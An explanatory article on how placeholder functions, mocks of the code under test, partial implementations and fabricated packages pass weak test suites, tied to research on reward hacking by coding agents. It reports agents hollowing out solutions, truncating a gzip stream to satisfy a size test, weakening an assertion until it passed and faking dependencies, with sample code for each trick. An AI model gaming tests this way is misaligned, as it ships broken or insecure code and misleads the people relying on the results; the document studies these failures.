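# Stubs, mocks and partial implementations that pass weak tests

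## What are tests, stubs and mocks, and how do tests become a reward?

Stubs, mocks and partial implementations can all take the place of finished code. Programmers used them long before language models, mostly for good reasons. A half-built program needs placeholders, and a test of one component often needs stand-ins for the components around it. They matter in AI because researchers now train and grade coding models (language models that write programs) largely by running the models' code against tests. If an empty function and a finished one both pass, both earn the same reward.

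### A function and its test

A unit test is a short program that runs one small piece of code on a chosen input and checks the output. The Python documentation's *unittest* page defines a test case as the smallest unit of testing and a test suite as a collection of test cases or smaller suites. When a suite is used to decide whether to accept code, the code usually has to pass every test in it.

Take a service that receives payment instructions from a partner and must make sure that each one is genuine. The two sides share a secret key. With every message the partner sends a signature, an HMAC, which is a checksum computed from the message and the key together, so that nobody without the key can produce it. The service then needs a function, `verify`, that returns True when the signature matches the message and False otherwise. Its last argument names the hash algorithm behind the checksum: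 sha256 unless the caller asks for another, such as sha512. A correct version, the reference solution, is short:

```python
# signing.py
import hmac

def verify(message, signature, key, algorithm="sha256"):
    expected = hmac.new(key, message, digestmod=algorithm).hexdigest()
    return hmac.compare_digest(expected, signature)
```

The first line of the body computes the checksum an honest sender would have produced and converts it to text. The second compares it with the received signature. The Python documentation's *hmac* page recommends `compare_digest` over `==` here, since an attacker could learn something from how long `==` takes.

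The first suite for this function has a single test, that a valid sha256 signature is accepted:

```python
# test_signing.py
import hmac
import signing

def test_accepts_valid_signature():
    key, message = b"secret", b"pay Ann 10"
    signature = hmac.new(key, message, digestmod="sha256").hexdigest()
    assert signing.verify(message, signature, key)
```

Every test needs an oracle, which is the source of the right answer. In this example, the oracle is an expected value, True, for a signature that the test makes with Python's own library. An oracle can also be a rule, such as that changing one character of a valid signature must change the answer to False. Property-based testing checks such rules on many generated inputs. A reference solution can also be an oracle. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing the results of coding benchmarks, has one AI agent write new tests from the task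 description and accepts a new test only if the reference solution passes it. A submission that fails such a test is wrong, even if it passed the original suite.

An oracle checks only the inputs that the tests run. The one test above runs every line of the reference solution, so its coverage (the share of lines that run during the tests) is 100%. But the test includes no signature that `verify` should reject.

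### From a test result to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, this program usually runs tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, describes how to produce such scorers in bulk. The pipeline starts from a merged pull request (a change that a project's maintainers accepted), separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its unfixed state. It then builds a script that must fail on the unfixed project and pass on the fixed one. The reward depends on whether the script passes when run on the model's attempt.

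That last check is sensible, but it runs the script on only two versions of the code. For `verify`, the single test fails on a project without the function and passes on the reference solution, so it qualifies as a scorer. The procedure doesn't try any versions in between. The Qwen team acknowledges that the check does not guarantee that the tests match the task, and names two resulting errors. A false positive is an incorrect solution that passes, which reinforces bad code in training. A false negative is a correct solution that fails.

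*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common ways to turn a test suite's results into a reward. If a program passes k of a problem's K tests, the binary reward is 1 when k = K and 0 otherwise, while the pass-rate reward is k/K.

A fuller suite for `verify` might have four tests, which check that it accepts a valid sha256 signature, accepts a valid sha512 signature, rejects an altered signature, and rejects a signature made with the wrong key. A function that always returns True passes only the first two, so it earns 0 under the binary reward and 0.5 under the pass rate. With the original one-test suite, it earns 1 under either.

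Partial credit exists because the binary reward can leave a model with nothing to learn from. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each attempt with the average of its group, so if sixteen attempts at a hard problem all score 0, the model gets no update. Li and colleagues found that rewarding the fraction of tests passed, or pass rate, mostly did not help. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, with both rewards under otherwise identical conditions. Under GRPO, their main model improved faster at first with the pass-rate reward, but the lead faded. By the end, the model solved 40.9% of test problems in a single attempt with the pass-rate reward and 40.6% with the binary reward. With sixteen attempts allowed, the binary reward was ahead, 57.6% to 55.6%.

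A higher pass rate does not necessarily mean that a half-finished program is closer to correct. One problem asked, for each cell in a grid, for the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. A brute-force program that divided enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while an attempt with the right method and a small mistake passed fewer. Li and colleagues had another model sort the failed attempts on 392 tasks into fixable ones and ones on the wrong track. Both kinds appeared in 318 tasks, and in 116 of those the best wrong-track attempt scored higher than the best fixable one. The sorting depends on one model's judgement, so the exact share is uncertain.

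Looser schemes reward even programs that pass no tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. These rewards were meant to steer a model away from crashes and missing output, which made up a large part of its failures. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) tried similar partial rewards in *Agnostics* and abandoned them. When they rewarded code that ran but gave wrong output, or code that passed only the public tests, their models were very likely to learn to exploit the reward, for example by submitting empty programs or by hard-coding the public tests' answers and calling the result a draft. They settled on a reward of 1 for matching every example and 0 for anything else.

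*Beyond Binary* (2026) still defends partial credit, and attributes its problems to easy tests, which outweigh progress on hard ones because there are more of them. After correcting for that and adding a signal for the whole suite, it reports gains of up to 8.83 points over its baselines in the share of problems solved at the first attempt. But the dispute over partial credit is about how to learn from failed tests, and neither a binary reward nor a well-weighted fraction can penalize a program for failing a case that no test covers.

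It also matters who wrote the tests and who can see them. An agent (a model working in a loop, reading files and running commands) can read or run visible tests as it works, while hidden tests run only after it has finished. *SpecBench* (2026) uses both. For a SQL database task, its visible tests exercise SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY one at a time, and its hidden tests include queries that can combine all three. Its "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

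Hidden tests can leak to the agent if they are left in its workspace. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gives agents a series of requests on one code base, at first graded each request inside the agent's own workspace. The tests stayed there afterwards, so an agent could read them during the next request. The published results come from a stricter run, which copied the agent's files before any hidden test entered the workspace and graded the throwaway copy. The leftover tests had raised scores by 4 to 5 percentage points for two models, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, even though they covered only behaviour that had to keep working, not the new feature. They helped agents avoid breaking that behaviour and also revealed names and conventions that the next request relied on.

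At the other extreme, the model writes the tests itself. In one experiment in *MONA* (2025), a model wrote tests and then code. Its reward for the code was mainly the fraction of its own tests that passed, so passing an easy test counted as much as passing a demanding one.

Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For coding models, it means getting the tests to pass without completing the task.

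Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does not prove that a program is a reward hack, because an honest attempt with a bug can produce the same results, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out. Such a bug would also widen *SpecBench*'s gap just as much. *Countdown-Code* therefore flags a solution only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns a hard-coded answer designed to pass them. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes weak tests that let a wrong program through from an agent that actively exploits an opening. *TestJack* gives the two cases separate verdicts, "incorrect despite passing" and "reward hack". A function that always returns True could be either, depending on how it came to be written, and the finished code may not show that. The neutral term "false positive" covers both cases.

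### Stand-ins in tests

Much of the vocabulary for stand-ins comes from Gerard Meszaros, a software consultant who catalogued testing techniques. In *Test Double Patterns*, Meszaros (2007) uses "test double" for an object that replaces a real component during a test, a name he took from the film industry's stunt double. Fowler (2007), in *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, brought Meszaros's five kinds of test double to a wide audience of programmers. To compare them, suppose a function `receive_payment` looks up the partner's key in a key store, calls `verify`, and emails a receipt.

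| Double | What it does | In a test of `receive_payment` |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fills a parameter; nothing uses it | An empty object in the place of a logger |
| Stub | Returns canned answers | A key store that always returns `b"secret"` |
| Fake | Works, but takes a shortcut unfit for production | A key store that keeps its keys in memory |
| Spy | Acts as a stub and records the calls it receives | A mailer that keeps a list of receipts for the test to inspect |
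| Mock | Carries expectations, set beforehand, about the calls it should receive | A mailer that fails the test unless exactly one receipt goes out |

Unlike the other doubles, a mock checks whether the code made the right calls. Fowler calls this behaviour verification, as opposed to the state verification that most tests do, which checks the state after the code has run. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the difference matters. A function charges a card and may try up to three times if the bank's service times out. The test replaces the bank with a double that times out once and then approves. A correct version stops at the approval, but a faulty one sends a third request. Both return True, so a check of the result passes both, and only the mock's expectation of exactly two calls exposes the fault.

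Using doubles is not a sign of shoddy testing. Ning and colleagues cite a finding by Spadini and colleagues that 83% of tests with mocks used them because the real dependency was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. Meszaros says that a double has to replace something the component under test depends on, never the component itself, and that at least one test should run without doubles. He calls stubbing out part of the component under test a common mistake among newcomers.

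Programmers use these terms more loosely than the table does, and many call any double a mock. O'Reilly's *xUnit Terminology*, an appendix to Meszaros's book, describes the names as "confusing and inconsistent". Python has added to the confusion, because the `Mock` class in its *unittest.mock* documentation can return canned values, record its calls and check them afterwards, so it can serve as a stub, a spy and a mock at once.

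"Stub" can mean a stand-in inside a test, but it can also mean a function whose real body nobody has written yet. Meszaros calls the second kind a temporary test stub, an empty shell with hard-coded return values that is replaced by the real component once that exists. Fowler describes how programmers use hard-coded values in test-driven development, where they write the tests before the code. They hard-code exactly the response that the test requires, get the test to pass, and then replace the hard-coded response with proper code. Stubs are ordinary practice in tests and in unfinished work, but a stub in delivered code is a placeholder that nobody has replaced with proper code.

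### Three cheap ways to pass

Here is the placeholder in delivered form:

```python
def verify(message, signature, key, algorithm="sha256"):
    return True
```

It passes the one-test suite, and it accepts every forged payment instruction that anyone cares to send.

The mocked test needs a setting like *MONA*'s, where the agent's own tests count. The function can stay wholly unwritten:

```python
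# signing.py
def verify(message, signature, key, algorithm="sha256"):
    raise NotImplementedError

# test_signing.py
import hmac
import signing
from unittest.mock import patch

def test_accepts_valid_signature():
    key, message = b"secret", b"pay Ann 10"
    signature = hmac.new(key, message, digestmod="sha256").hexdigest()
    with patch("signing.verify", return_value=True):
        assert signing.verify(message, signature, key)
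```

Inside the `with` block, `patch` replaces `signing.verify` with a mock that returns True, then restores the original afterwards. The test therefore checks only that a mock configured to return True returns True. It has the same name and first two lines as the honest test. A hidden suite that someone else wrote would call the real function and fail.

The partial implementation is the most respectable of the three:

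```python
def verify(message, signature, key, algorithm="sha256"):
    expected = hmac.new(key, message, digestmod="sha256").hexdigest()
    return hmac.compare_digest(expected, signature)
```

The partial implementation differs from the reference solution in one word. It computes a real checksum and rejects forgeries, but it ignores `algorithm`. If a caller asks for sha512, it rejects valid sha512 signatures and accepts sha256 signatures. On the imaginary four-test suite, it would fail one test and get 0.75 under the pass-rate reward.

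The placeholder, the mocked test and the partial implementation all pass using code that the agent was allowed to write. This makes them different from editing someone else's tests, looking up memorised outputs, or ending the test process before a failure can register.

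## How can a placeholder pass a whole test suite?

The placeholder version of `verify` passes its suite because the suite has only one test, and the placeholder always returns the correct answer to that test. Adding tests helps only if their assertions rule out more wrong programs, and even a long suite can rule out very few.

### The right answer is also the default

A Python function whose body is just `pass` returns None, and a programmer writing a placeholder will usually return True, False, 0 or an empty list. If a test expects one of these values, the matching placeholder passes.

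Suppose that whoever wrote the suite for `verify` worried only about forgeries, and so tested only that it rejects an altered signature:

```python
# signing.py
def verify(message, signature, key, algorithm="sha256"):
    pass

# test_signing.py
import hmac
import signing

def test_rejects_altered_signature():
    key, message = b"secret", b"pay Ann 10"
    signature = hmac.new(key, message, digestmod="sha256").hexdigest()
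    altered = signature[:-1] + ("1" if signature[-1] == "0" else "0")
    assert not signing.verify(message, altered, key)
```

The empty function returns None, which Python treats as false, so the test passes. It would also pass tests that try the wrong key, an empty signature or a signature for a different message. In production it would reject every genuine payment, so someone would notice within minutes. `return True` is more dangerous because everything appears to work until the first forgery.

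The same thing happens wherever the correct result in a test is empty or zero. A function that lists a customer's overdue invoices should return an empty list for a customer who has none, and a function that counts the errors in a log should return 0 for a clean log. Programmers are right to test such edge cases, but the placeholders `return []` and `return 0` pass any number of these tests.

Checking that the tests fail before the work starts, as the Qwen team's pipeline does, doesn't show that they would reject a placeholder. If `verify` does not exist yet, any test that calls it crashes, whatever the test asserts. *TestJack* runs a benchmark's tests on the unpatched project to find the ones that already pass and so provide no evidence about the submission. That works when the task is to change an existing function. For a missing function, someone would first have to add an empty one and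 see which tests still pass, which is close to what one form of mutation testing does.

### The test never checks the answer

Some tests run the code and check only that nothing went wrong, or that the result is the right sort of thing:

```python
def test_returns_a_boolean():
    result = signing.verify(b"pay Ann 10", "0" * 64, b"secret")
    assert isinstance(result, bool)
```

Both `return True` and `return False` pass this test, which also reaches 100% coverage on the reference solution. Tests that check only an array's shape or whether a report file exists have the same weakness, since an array of zeros can have any shape and the file can be empty.

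Researchers found a case of this in automated program repair, which uses software to fix bugs and long predates language models that could write useful code. GenProg, its best-known system, starts from a faulty C program and a test suite that the program partly fails. It deletes statements, or copies them from elsewhere in the program, until it finds a version that passes every test. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software.

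In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that result. They ran each patched program on the suite's inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 patches, which they call "plausible", gave the right output every time. The other 304 had passed because some of the scripts used to test patches did not check outputs.

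For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system to report success (0) or failure. They accepted 137 wrong patches out of 155. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, the library's developers wrote these scripts. The scripts may have served them well enough, because a person fixing an image library is trying to get the image right.

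GenProg's harness ran the PHP tests with a script that was also written in PHP. It ran that script on the patched PHP interpreter, so a patch that broke the interpreter could also break the checker. The harness then looked only at the part of the result that holds the exit code. The operating system records a crash in a different part, so a test script that crashed counted as a success. Qi and colleagues' conference slides show that the harness accepted the patch `main(){ exit(0); }`, which makes the whole PHP interpreter quit immediately and report success.

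### A corrupted output satisfies the comparison

Sometimes a test author can't specify the exact output in advance. For instance, two correct compression programs may produce different bytes from the same file. The author then checks a property, such as that the output is smaller than the input or that a list is in ascending order. Many wrong outputs also have these properties. An empty list is in ascending order, and an empty output is smaller than any non-empty input.

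*TestJack* overturned about a third of the passing submissions it audited. It gives an example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks with handwritten tests meant to avoid the weaknesses of older suites. The task concerned snapshots (saved states) in wazero, a system for running WebAssembly programs. An official test required one compressed snapshot to be shorter than another.

The submission compressed its data into a valid gzip stream. If the stream was not shorter than the one it had to beat, the code cut off the end to make it one byte shorter than that one. A comment beside the cut reads "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". A gzip stream without its end is corrupt, so anyone who later tried to restore the snapshot would find it damaged. The submission passed because the test never decompressed anything. *TestJack* suggests adding a test that builds a snapshot and decompresses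 it.

Most of this submission could be real code, and only a few lines are fake. A reviewer who expects a placeholder to look like `return True` could easily miss them, though they have the same effect. The task required the code to shrink the snapshot, but it only shrinks the length.

### Faking it on purpose

Kent Beck, who helped to popularise test-driven development, calls the temporary hard-coded answer that Fowler describes "Fake It". His *Test-Driven Development* (2002) tells programmers to get a failing test to pass quickly, "committing whatever sins necessary", and to clean up afterwards. *Green Bar Patterns*, O'Reilly's online preview of his chapter on such techniques, gives the example of a testing tool that has to print a summary of its results. The first version returns the fixed text "1 run, 0 failed". The next version replaces the 1 with a variable that counts the runs.

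Beck's equality example closely resembles `verify`. He is writing a class for sums of money, and his first test checks that $5 equals $5. His first version of the comparison is `return true`, which passes. He then adds a test that $5 does not equal $6. No constant can pass both tests, so he has to write code that compares the amounts.

He calls this "triangulation", after the way two receiving stations can locate a radio transmitter when one alone can't. The rule is to generalise the code only when at least two examples require it. The same applies to multiplication: a constant 10 passes a test that $5 times 2 is $10, but fails a second test that $5 times 3 is $15.

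For `verify`, triangulation means having at least one signature to accept and one to reject. Neither `return True` nor an empty body passes both tests. But a good deal depends on which signature the test author picks for rejection. If it is the text "not a signature", this function passes:

```python
def verify(message, signature, key, algorithm="sha256"):
    return len(signature) == 64
```

A function that checks only whether a signature has 64 characters can pass a test suite with one valid sha256 signature and one that is too short, because a sha256 signature written in hex always has 64 characters. The function never uses the key, and it accepts any other 64 characters. A better invalid example is a valid signature with one character changed, which the function wrongly accepts. Two tests with different expected answers rule out a function that always returns the same value, but they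 catch any other shortcut only if it gives the wrong answer on at least one of them.

Beck didn't treat triangulation as proof. He writes that he uses it only when he is unsure how to generalise, and otherwise just writes the real code. After the second test, his comparison still didn't handle comparing $5 with null or with something that isn't money, so he put both cases on a to-do list. His preface also says that tests alone cannot show that security software has met its goals, because security depends on human judgement as well, and this applies directly to `verify`.

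Beck's "fake it" method is safe because he knows that `return true` is temporary and has a list of what is missing. An agent rewarded only for passing the tests earns the full reward at the "fake it" stage, so the reward gives it no incentive to go further.

### Repair by deletion

GenProg's 110 plausible patches passed their test suites by producing the right output for every test input. Qi and colleagues examined each patch and found that only 5 were correct, covering 2 defects. For each of the others, they had a test input on which the patched program behaved incorrectly.

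Most of the patches looked complicated, but 104 of the 110 had the same effect as either deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit` so that the code after it never runs.

Suppose `verify` has a bug that makes it reject valid sha512 signatures, and its suite tests only that it accepts valid signatures. The quickest way to make the failing sha512 test pass is to delete the comparison, after which the function accepts everything. Qi and colleagues repeatedly found patches that removed a check when a test failed because the check fired wrongly and no test required it to fire. One such patch removed an integer overflow check from libtiff, which brought back an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run arbitrary code. Other patches removed ordinary features that the suite barely tested. One left gzip unable to decompress non-zero files.

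Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality. It can make an `if` condition always true or always false, insert a `return` before a statement, or delete a statement. The inserted `return` gives back NULL in a function that returns a pointer, and 0 or -1 in one that returns an integer. A function that starts with such a `return` is the placeholder from the first section, produced automatically. C treats any integer other than 0 as true, so a `return -1` at the top of a C version of `verify` would typically make it accept every signature.

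Kali tries these edits on up to 500 of the statements most likely to be involved in the failure. This produced fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per defect, and Kali typically found a passing one in tens of minutes. The table compares it with GenProg and two related systems: RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which tries to skip equivalent edits.

| System | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
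|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | (built for this comparison) | 27 of 105 | 3 | all, by design |

The plausible counts include the correct patches. For RSRepair, Qi and colleagues examined only the first five patches for each defect.

Kali, which could not write new logic, did at least as well on both counts as the three systems that could. The test suites were too weak to distinguish repairing a feature from removing it. Deletion is sometimes the right fix, though. For two of Kali's three correct patches, the developers' fix also just deleted an `if` statement. Even Kali's wrong patches often changed the same line or function as the developers' fix, and Qi and colleagues recommend Kali as a way to locate bugs.

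Qi and colleagues concluded that 36 of the benchmark's 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the software did, not bugs. But *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) found a similar pattern when it tested Java versions of GenProg and Kali, and a third system, Nopol, on 224 other bugs. The researchers checked 42 plausible patches by hand and found 8 that were undoubtedly correct. Only one person judged each patch, which makes that count less reliable.

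Qi and colleagues found that stronger tests eliminated GenProg's wrong patches but did not help it repair any more defects. They repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the cases where it had failed. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. They added two more tests to catch those and ran it a third time, and it produced no patches.

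They give two possible reasons. GenProg can only delete or reuse lines already in the program, and the correct fix for most of these defects needs something else. It also had almost nothing to guide its search, because most of the faulty programs already passed every test but one, which left no partial progress to reward. The second problem also arises in reinforcement learning, where it is the usual argument for partial credit. The first applies much less to a language model, which can write code that the program never contained. Better tests should therefore help a language model more than they helped GenProg, because the model can often write a correct solution.

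### Hollow implementations in terminal tasks

Modern benchmarks have let similar work pass. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which an agent works through a command line, for example to write a script, configure a service or train a model. Each task has its own test suite, called a verifier. While reviewing one such benchmark, they had noticed that more than 15% of its verifiers would accept work that did not do the task.

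Bercovich and colleagues took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and added an instruction to each prompt telling the agent to get past the verifier without doing the task properly. A language model sorted the results of more than 40,000 attempts, and 395 tasks looked vulnerable. The researchers then ran a second, more persistent round of attempts on those tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They confirmed 331 as hackable, about 18% of the 1,860. The share in individual benchmarks ranged from 13% to 24%.

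The second round produced 3,632 successful hacks. The largest category, "hollow-implementation", covers solutions that pass all the tests but contain no meaningful logic. It includes 2,243 of the hacks (about 62%), more than twice as many as the next category. The categories overlap, and a typical hack carries nearly two labels, so some of these solutions also used other tricks and are not plain placeholders.

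The agents were instructed to find a way to pass without doing the work, and the second round used only tasks that had already been exploited at least once, so these figures can't show how often an agent with an ordinary prompt submits a hollow solution. They are better evidence about the verifiers, since each of the 331 accepted at least one submission that should have failed. The number of weak verifiers could be higher than 331, because a task may have a loophole that these agents didn't find.

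In the second round, the prompt told the models to look for a way around the task. Claude Opus 4.6 still solved it legitimately in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts, compared with 38 of 2,163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 151 of 1,664 for GPT-5.4. The data don't show whether Claude ignored the instruction, couldn't find a workaround, or found the legitimate solution easier.

Bercovich and colleagues also tested whether a second model, GPT-5.4, could spot the hacks by reading the record of the agent's work. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate solutions. It caught 82% of the hacks when the record included the agent's reasoning, and 44% when the record contained only the agent's commands and their results. These rates cover all of the hacks together, and the rate for hollow implementations alone could be higher or lower. An agent told to cheat may also discuss its plan more openly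 than one that drifts into a shortcut, so the 82% may overstate detection in ordinary use.

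## When does a mock replace the very thing being tested?

The line `patch("signing.verify", return_value=True)` can appear in a sound test or a worthless one, depending on which code the test exists to check. Take a web handler, the function that a server runs when a request arrives. This one accepts a payment instruction if `verify` returns True and refuses it otherwise. (The web's status codes for success and refusal are 200 and 403.)

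```python
# handler.py
import signing

def handle_payment(message, signature, key):
    if signing.verify(message, signature, key):
        return 200
    return 403

# test_handler.py
from unittest.mock import patch
import handler

def test_refuses_bad_signature():
    with patch("signing.verify", return_value=False) as double:
        status = handler.handle_payment(b"pay Ann 10", "abc", b"secret")
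    assert status == 403
    double.assert_called_once_with(b"pay Ann 10", "abc", b"secret")
```

This test runs the handler's code and fails if the handler ignores the result of `verify` or passes the arguments in the wrong order. A bug in `verify` can't affect the test, so a failure points to the handler. The mocked test from the first section contains almost the same `patch` line, but there `verify` is the component under test. None of its code runs, so the test can't detect a bug in it. Mutants of a mocked component survive for the same reason.

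It is not enough to leave the component under test in place and mock only what it depends on. This test follows that rule:

```python
def test_accepts_valid_signature():
    with patch("hmac.compare_digest", return_value=True):
        assert signing.verify(b"pay Ann 10", "anything", b"secret")
```

The True that the test checks comes straight from the mock, so `verify` could compute its checksum with the wrong key and still pass. The test has this flaw even though the mock replaces only a library function and both lines of the real `verify` run, giving 100% coverage. In the handler's test, by contrast, the handler's own code selects the branch that returns the 403.

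Like the mocked test in the first section, this one helps an agent only if the agent's own tests count. The handler's test can also let bad code through if nobody tests `verify` separately. A hidden suite that mocks `verify` in every test would pass with an empty `verify`, even if the agent changed no tests.

### How often agents add mocks

Hora and Robbes (2026) studied about 1.25 million commits (saved changes to a code base) from 2025 in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* The commits came from 2,168 GitHub repositories, mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, that contained configuration files for Claude Code, Copilot or Cursor. They counted a commit as an agent's if its author or co-author line named a coding agent. Of the 48,563 agent commits, 11,035 added or changed test files.

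They then searched those test files for new names containing "mock", "stub", "spy", "fake" or "dummy", and for Python's `patch`. They counted a commit as adding mocks if it had at least one new name that matched. Agents added mocks in 3,934 of their 11,035 test commits (36%), compared with 40,966 of 158,326 (26%) for all other test commits. Hora and Robbes checked 100 of the flagged commits by hand and found that 94 contained mocks.

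The gap is smaller within individual projects. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median shares were 27% for agents and 24% for everyone else, a negligible effect. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, they were 36% and 28%, a small effect. Some of the overall ten-point gap therefore probably comes from the kinds of project that use agents.

These counts can't show whether the mocks were a mistake. The sound test of `handle_payment` and the empty test of `verify` would each count once, because both use `patch`. Hora and Robbes did not check whether any test missed a fault, and they leave test quality to future work. The measure also isn't adjusted for commit size, and a larger commit is more likely to contain at least one mock. Some of the "other" commits may contain code that a model wrote and a person committed under their own name.

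Agents may not always follow written instructions about mocking either. The browser-use project's configuration file tells agents never to mock anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits in the project that added mocks, and two of them seemed to mock something else.

### When the canned answer is wrong

Even a mock in the right place can mislead if it behaves differently from the real component. `compare_digest` accepts text only if every character is ASCII, so a signature containing "é" makes it raise an error, and `verify` then raises one too. The handler's tests use mocks that only return True or False, so they all pass without covering this error. In production, the handler crashes on any request with such a signature.

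Python's `patch` can catch some mismatches between a mock and the real function. With the `autospec` option, it gives the mock the same parameters as the real function, so a call with too many arguments fails. It doesn't check whether the canned return value matches what the real function would return. As Hora and Robbes point out, a test with mocks offers assurance only while the mocks match the real code, and the real code keeps changing.

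A mock with a wrong canned answer can let faulty code pass, and how this happens depends on who wrote the mock. If a benchmark's hidden tests contain an outdated mock, the agent can pass by writing code that fits it. If the agent writes both the code and the test, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, and the test will still pass.

Ning and colleagues measured how well models write test doubles. They collected 165 test suites for code from real projects, 59 in Java and 106 in Python. They removed the lines that create mock objects, the stubs that set the canned answers, and the assertions about which calls the code should make, then had a model fill the gaps. The code under test was always correct. For the agents, they also deleted the dependencies' source code from the workspace, so the agents had to infer how the real components behave.

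Ning and colleagues first checked whether the completed tests passed. They then measured fidelity, or how closely the new lines matched those in a reference suite. For each stub, they compared the object, the method, its arguments, the kind of response and the value returned. The resulting F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model leaves out reference lines or adds lines that don't match.

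Their last measure was fault detection. They introduced faults into the way the code calls its dependencies, such as making a call twice, dropping it, changing an argument, making a forbidden call or swapping the order of two calls. They kept only the faults that the ordinary assertions missed and the reference suite's call assertions caught. The score is the share of these faults that the generated tests caught.

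The evaluation covered six models on their own and three agents: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. All three agents ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro, so the fairest comparison is with that model working alone.

| Measure | DeepSeek alone | DeepSeek in the three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Java tests that pass | 44% | 71% to 89% |
| Python tests that pass | 87% | 79% to 96% |
| Fidelity of call assertions, Java (F1) | 70 | 57 to 67 |
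| Fidelity of stubs, Python (F1) | 64 | 49 to 50 |
| Call faults caught, Java | 69% | 60% to 71% |
| Call faults caught, Python | 97.5% | 70% to 90% |

The agents could run and repair their tests, which helped a great deal with getting the Java tests to pass but did not make them better at checking the code. The Java comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the researchers scored fidelity and fault detection only on passing tests, and the agents got more tests to pass, presumably including harder ones. This explanation is weaker for Python, where DeepSeek alone got nearly as many tests to pass as the agents did on average, but the agents' tests caught fewer faults.

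In one case from Zipkin, a tool for tracing requests through a system, Claude Code weakened a test while repairing it. The reference test requires exactly two calls to a method that looks up a database version. Claude Code first wrote an assertion that expected one call, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to "at least once". The test passed, but it would no longer fail if the method were called a third time.

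In a case from the database library MyBatis, the reference test requires the code to call one method and never call another. The generated test didn't check that the second method was never called, so it accepted a faulty version that called it. Ning and colleagues sorted the agents' errors by hand and found that mistakes in call assertions were the most common type, appearing in 67% of the Java cases and 82% of the Python ones.

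More time helped the agents pass more Java tests but made little difference to the fidelity of their call assertions. With a limit of one minute per task, they passed about 10% of the Java tests on average, and with ten minutes they passed 92%. The fidelity of their Java call assertions was 62 with five minutes and 59 with ten.

The fidelity scores probably understate how good some of the tests are, because a test can differ from the reference and still be sound. The researchers wrote the Python suites and raised the number of call assertions in the Java suites from 61 to 126. They also count it as an error when a model uses a real object where the reference has a mock. In one case the model created an ordinary configuration object and filled it with settings, which many programmers would prefer. The fault-detection scores are better evidence, although they also depend on the reference, which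 catches 100% of the chosen faults by construction.

### A mock in the production code

A mock can also end up in the code that the service runs. Suppose that the partner supplies its own package for checking signatures, `partner_sdk`, and an agent writes `verify` on a machine that doesn't have it:

```python
# signing.py
try:
    from partner_sdk import check_signature
except ImportError:
    def check_signature(*args):
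        return True  # mock for local development

def verify(message, signature, key, algorithm="sha256"):
    return check_signature(message, signature, key, algorithm)
```

This code works when the package is installed, but when the package is missing, it accepts every signature and shows no error message. The placeholder in the first section accepts forgeries on every machine, so a single test with a forged signature exposes it. This version passes that test on any machine that has the package, but it will accept forgeries if someone later deploys the service on a machine without it.

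The agent can do this by writing only the production code, without control over any test. The outcome then depends on the machine where the tests run. A suite that includes a forged signature and runs without the package would catch the mock, as would a test that removes the package and requires `verify` to fail loudly.

It is hard to say how often agents leave such code behind, because Hora and Robbes searched only test files, and Ning and colleagues asked models only for the test doubles in a suite.

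### A package the agent cannot install

The fake can also sit outside the project. Suppose `signing.py` imports `partner_sdk` with no fallback, and the partner gives that package only to registered customers. An agent without an account can write and install its own `partner_sdk` package, with a `check_signature` that returns True. The import then works and the tests pass. The project's files don't change, so a reviewer who reads only the changes to the project will find nothing wrong.

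Programmers openly write stand-ins for a package to test their own code while the real one is unavailable. A stand-in becomes illegitimate when the task is to set up the project so that it works, because the tests then check the installation, including the missing package. An agent can pass the tests this way only if it controls the environment and the grader runs the tests in the environment the agent leaves behind.

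*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, describes experiments on this behaviour. Matter built four small projects, each of which needs an invented package that the agent has no legitimate way to get. The first package is on a private server that requires a password, and the second is on a server that only machines inside a company network can reach. The third is available only through a vendor's own channel, for example after registration, and the fourth is on a server whose security certificate computers don't trust by default.

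The tests in these projects need the missing package, so they can pass only if the agent writes a replacement or changes the tests. Because Matter counts both as fabrication, a pass is enough to establish it without reading the agent's logs or guessing its intentions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have refused to fabricate the package, got stuck or run out of time.

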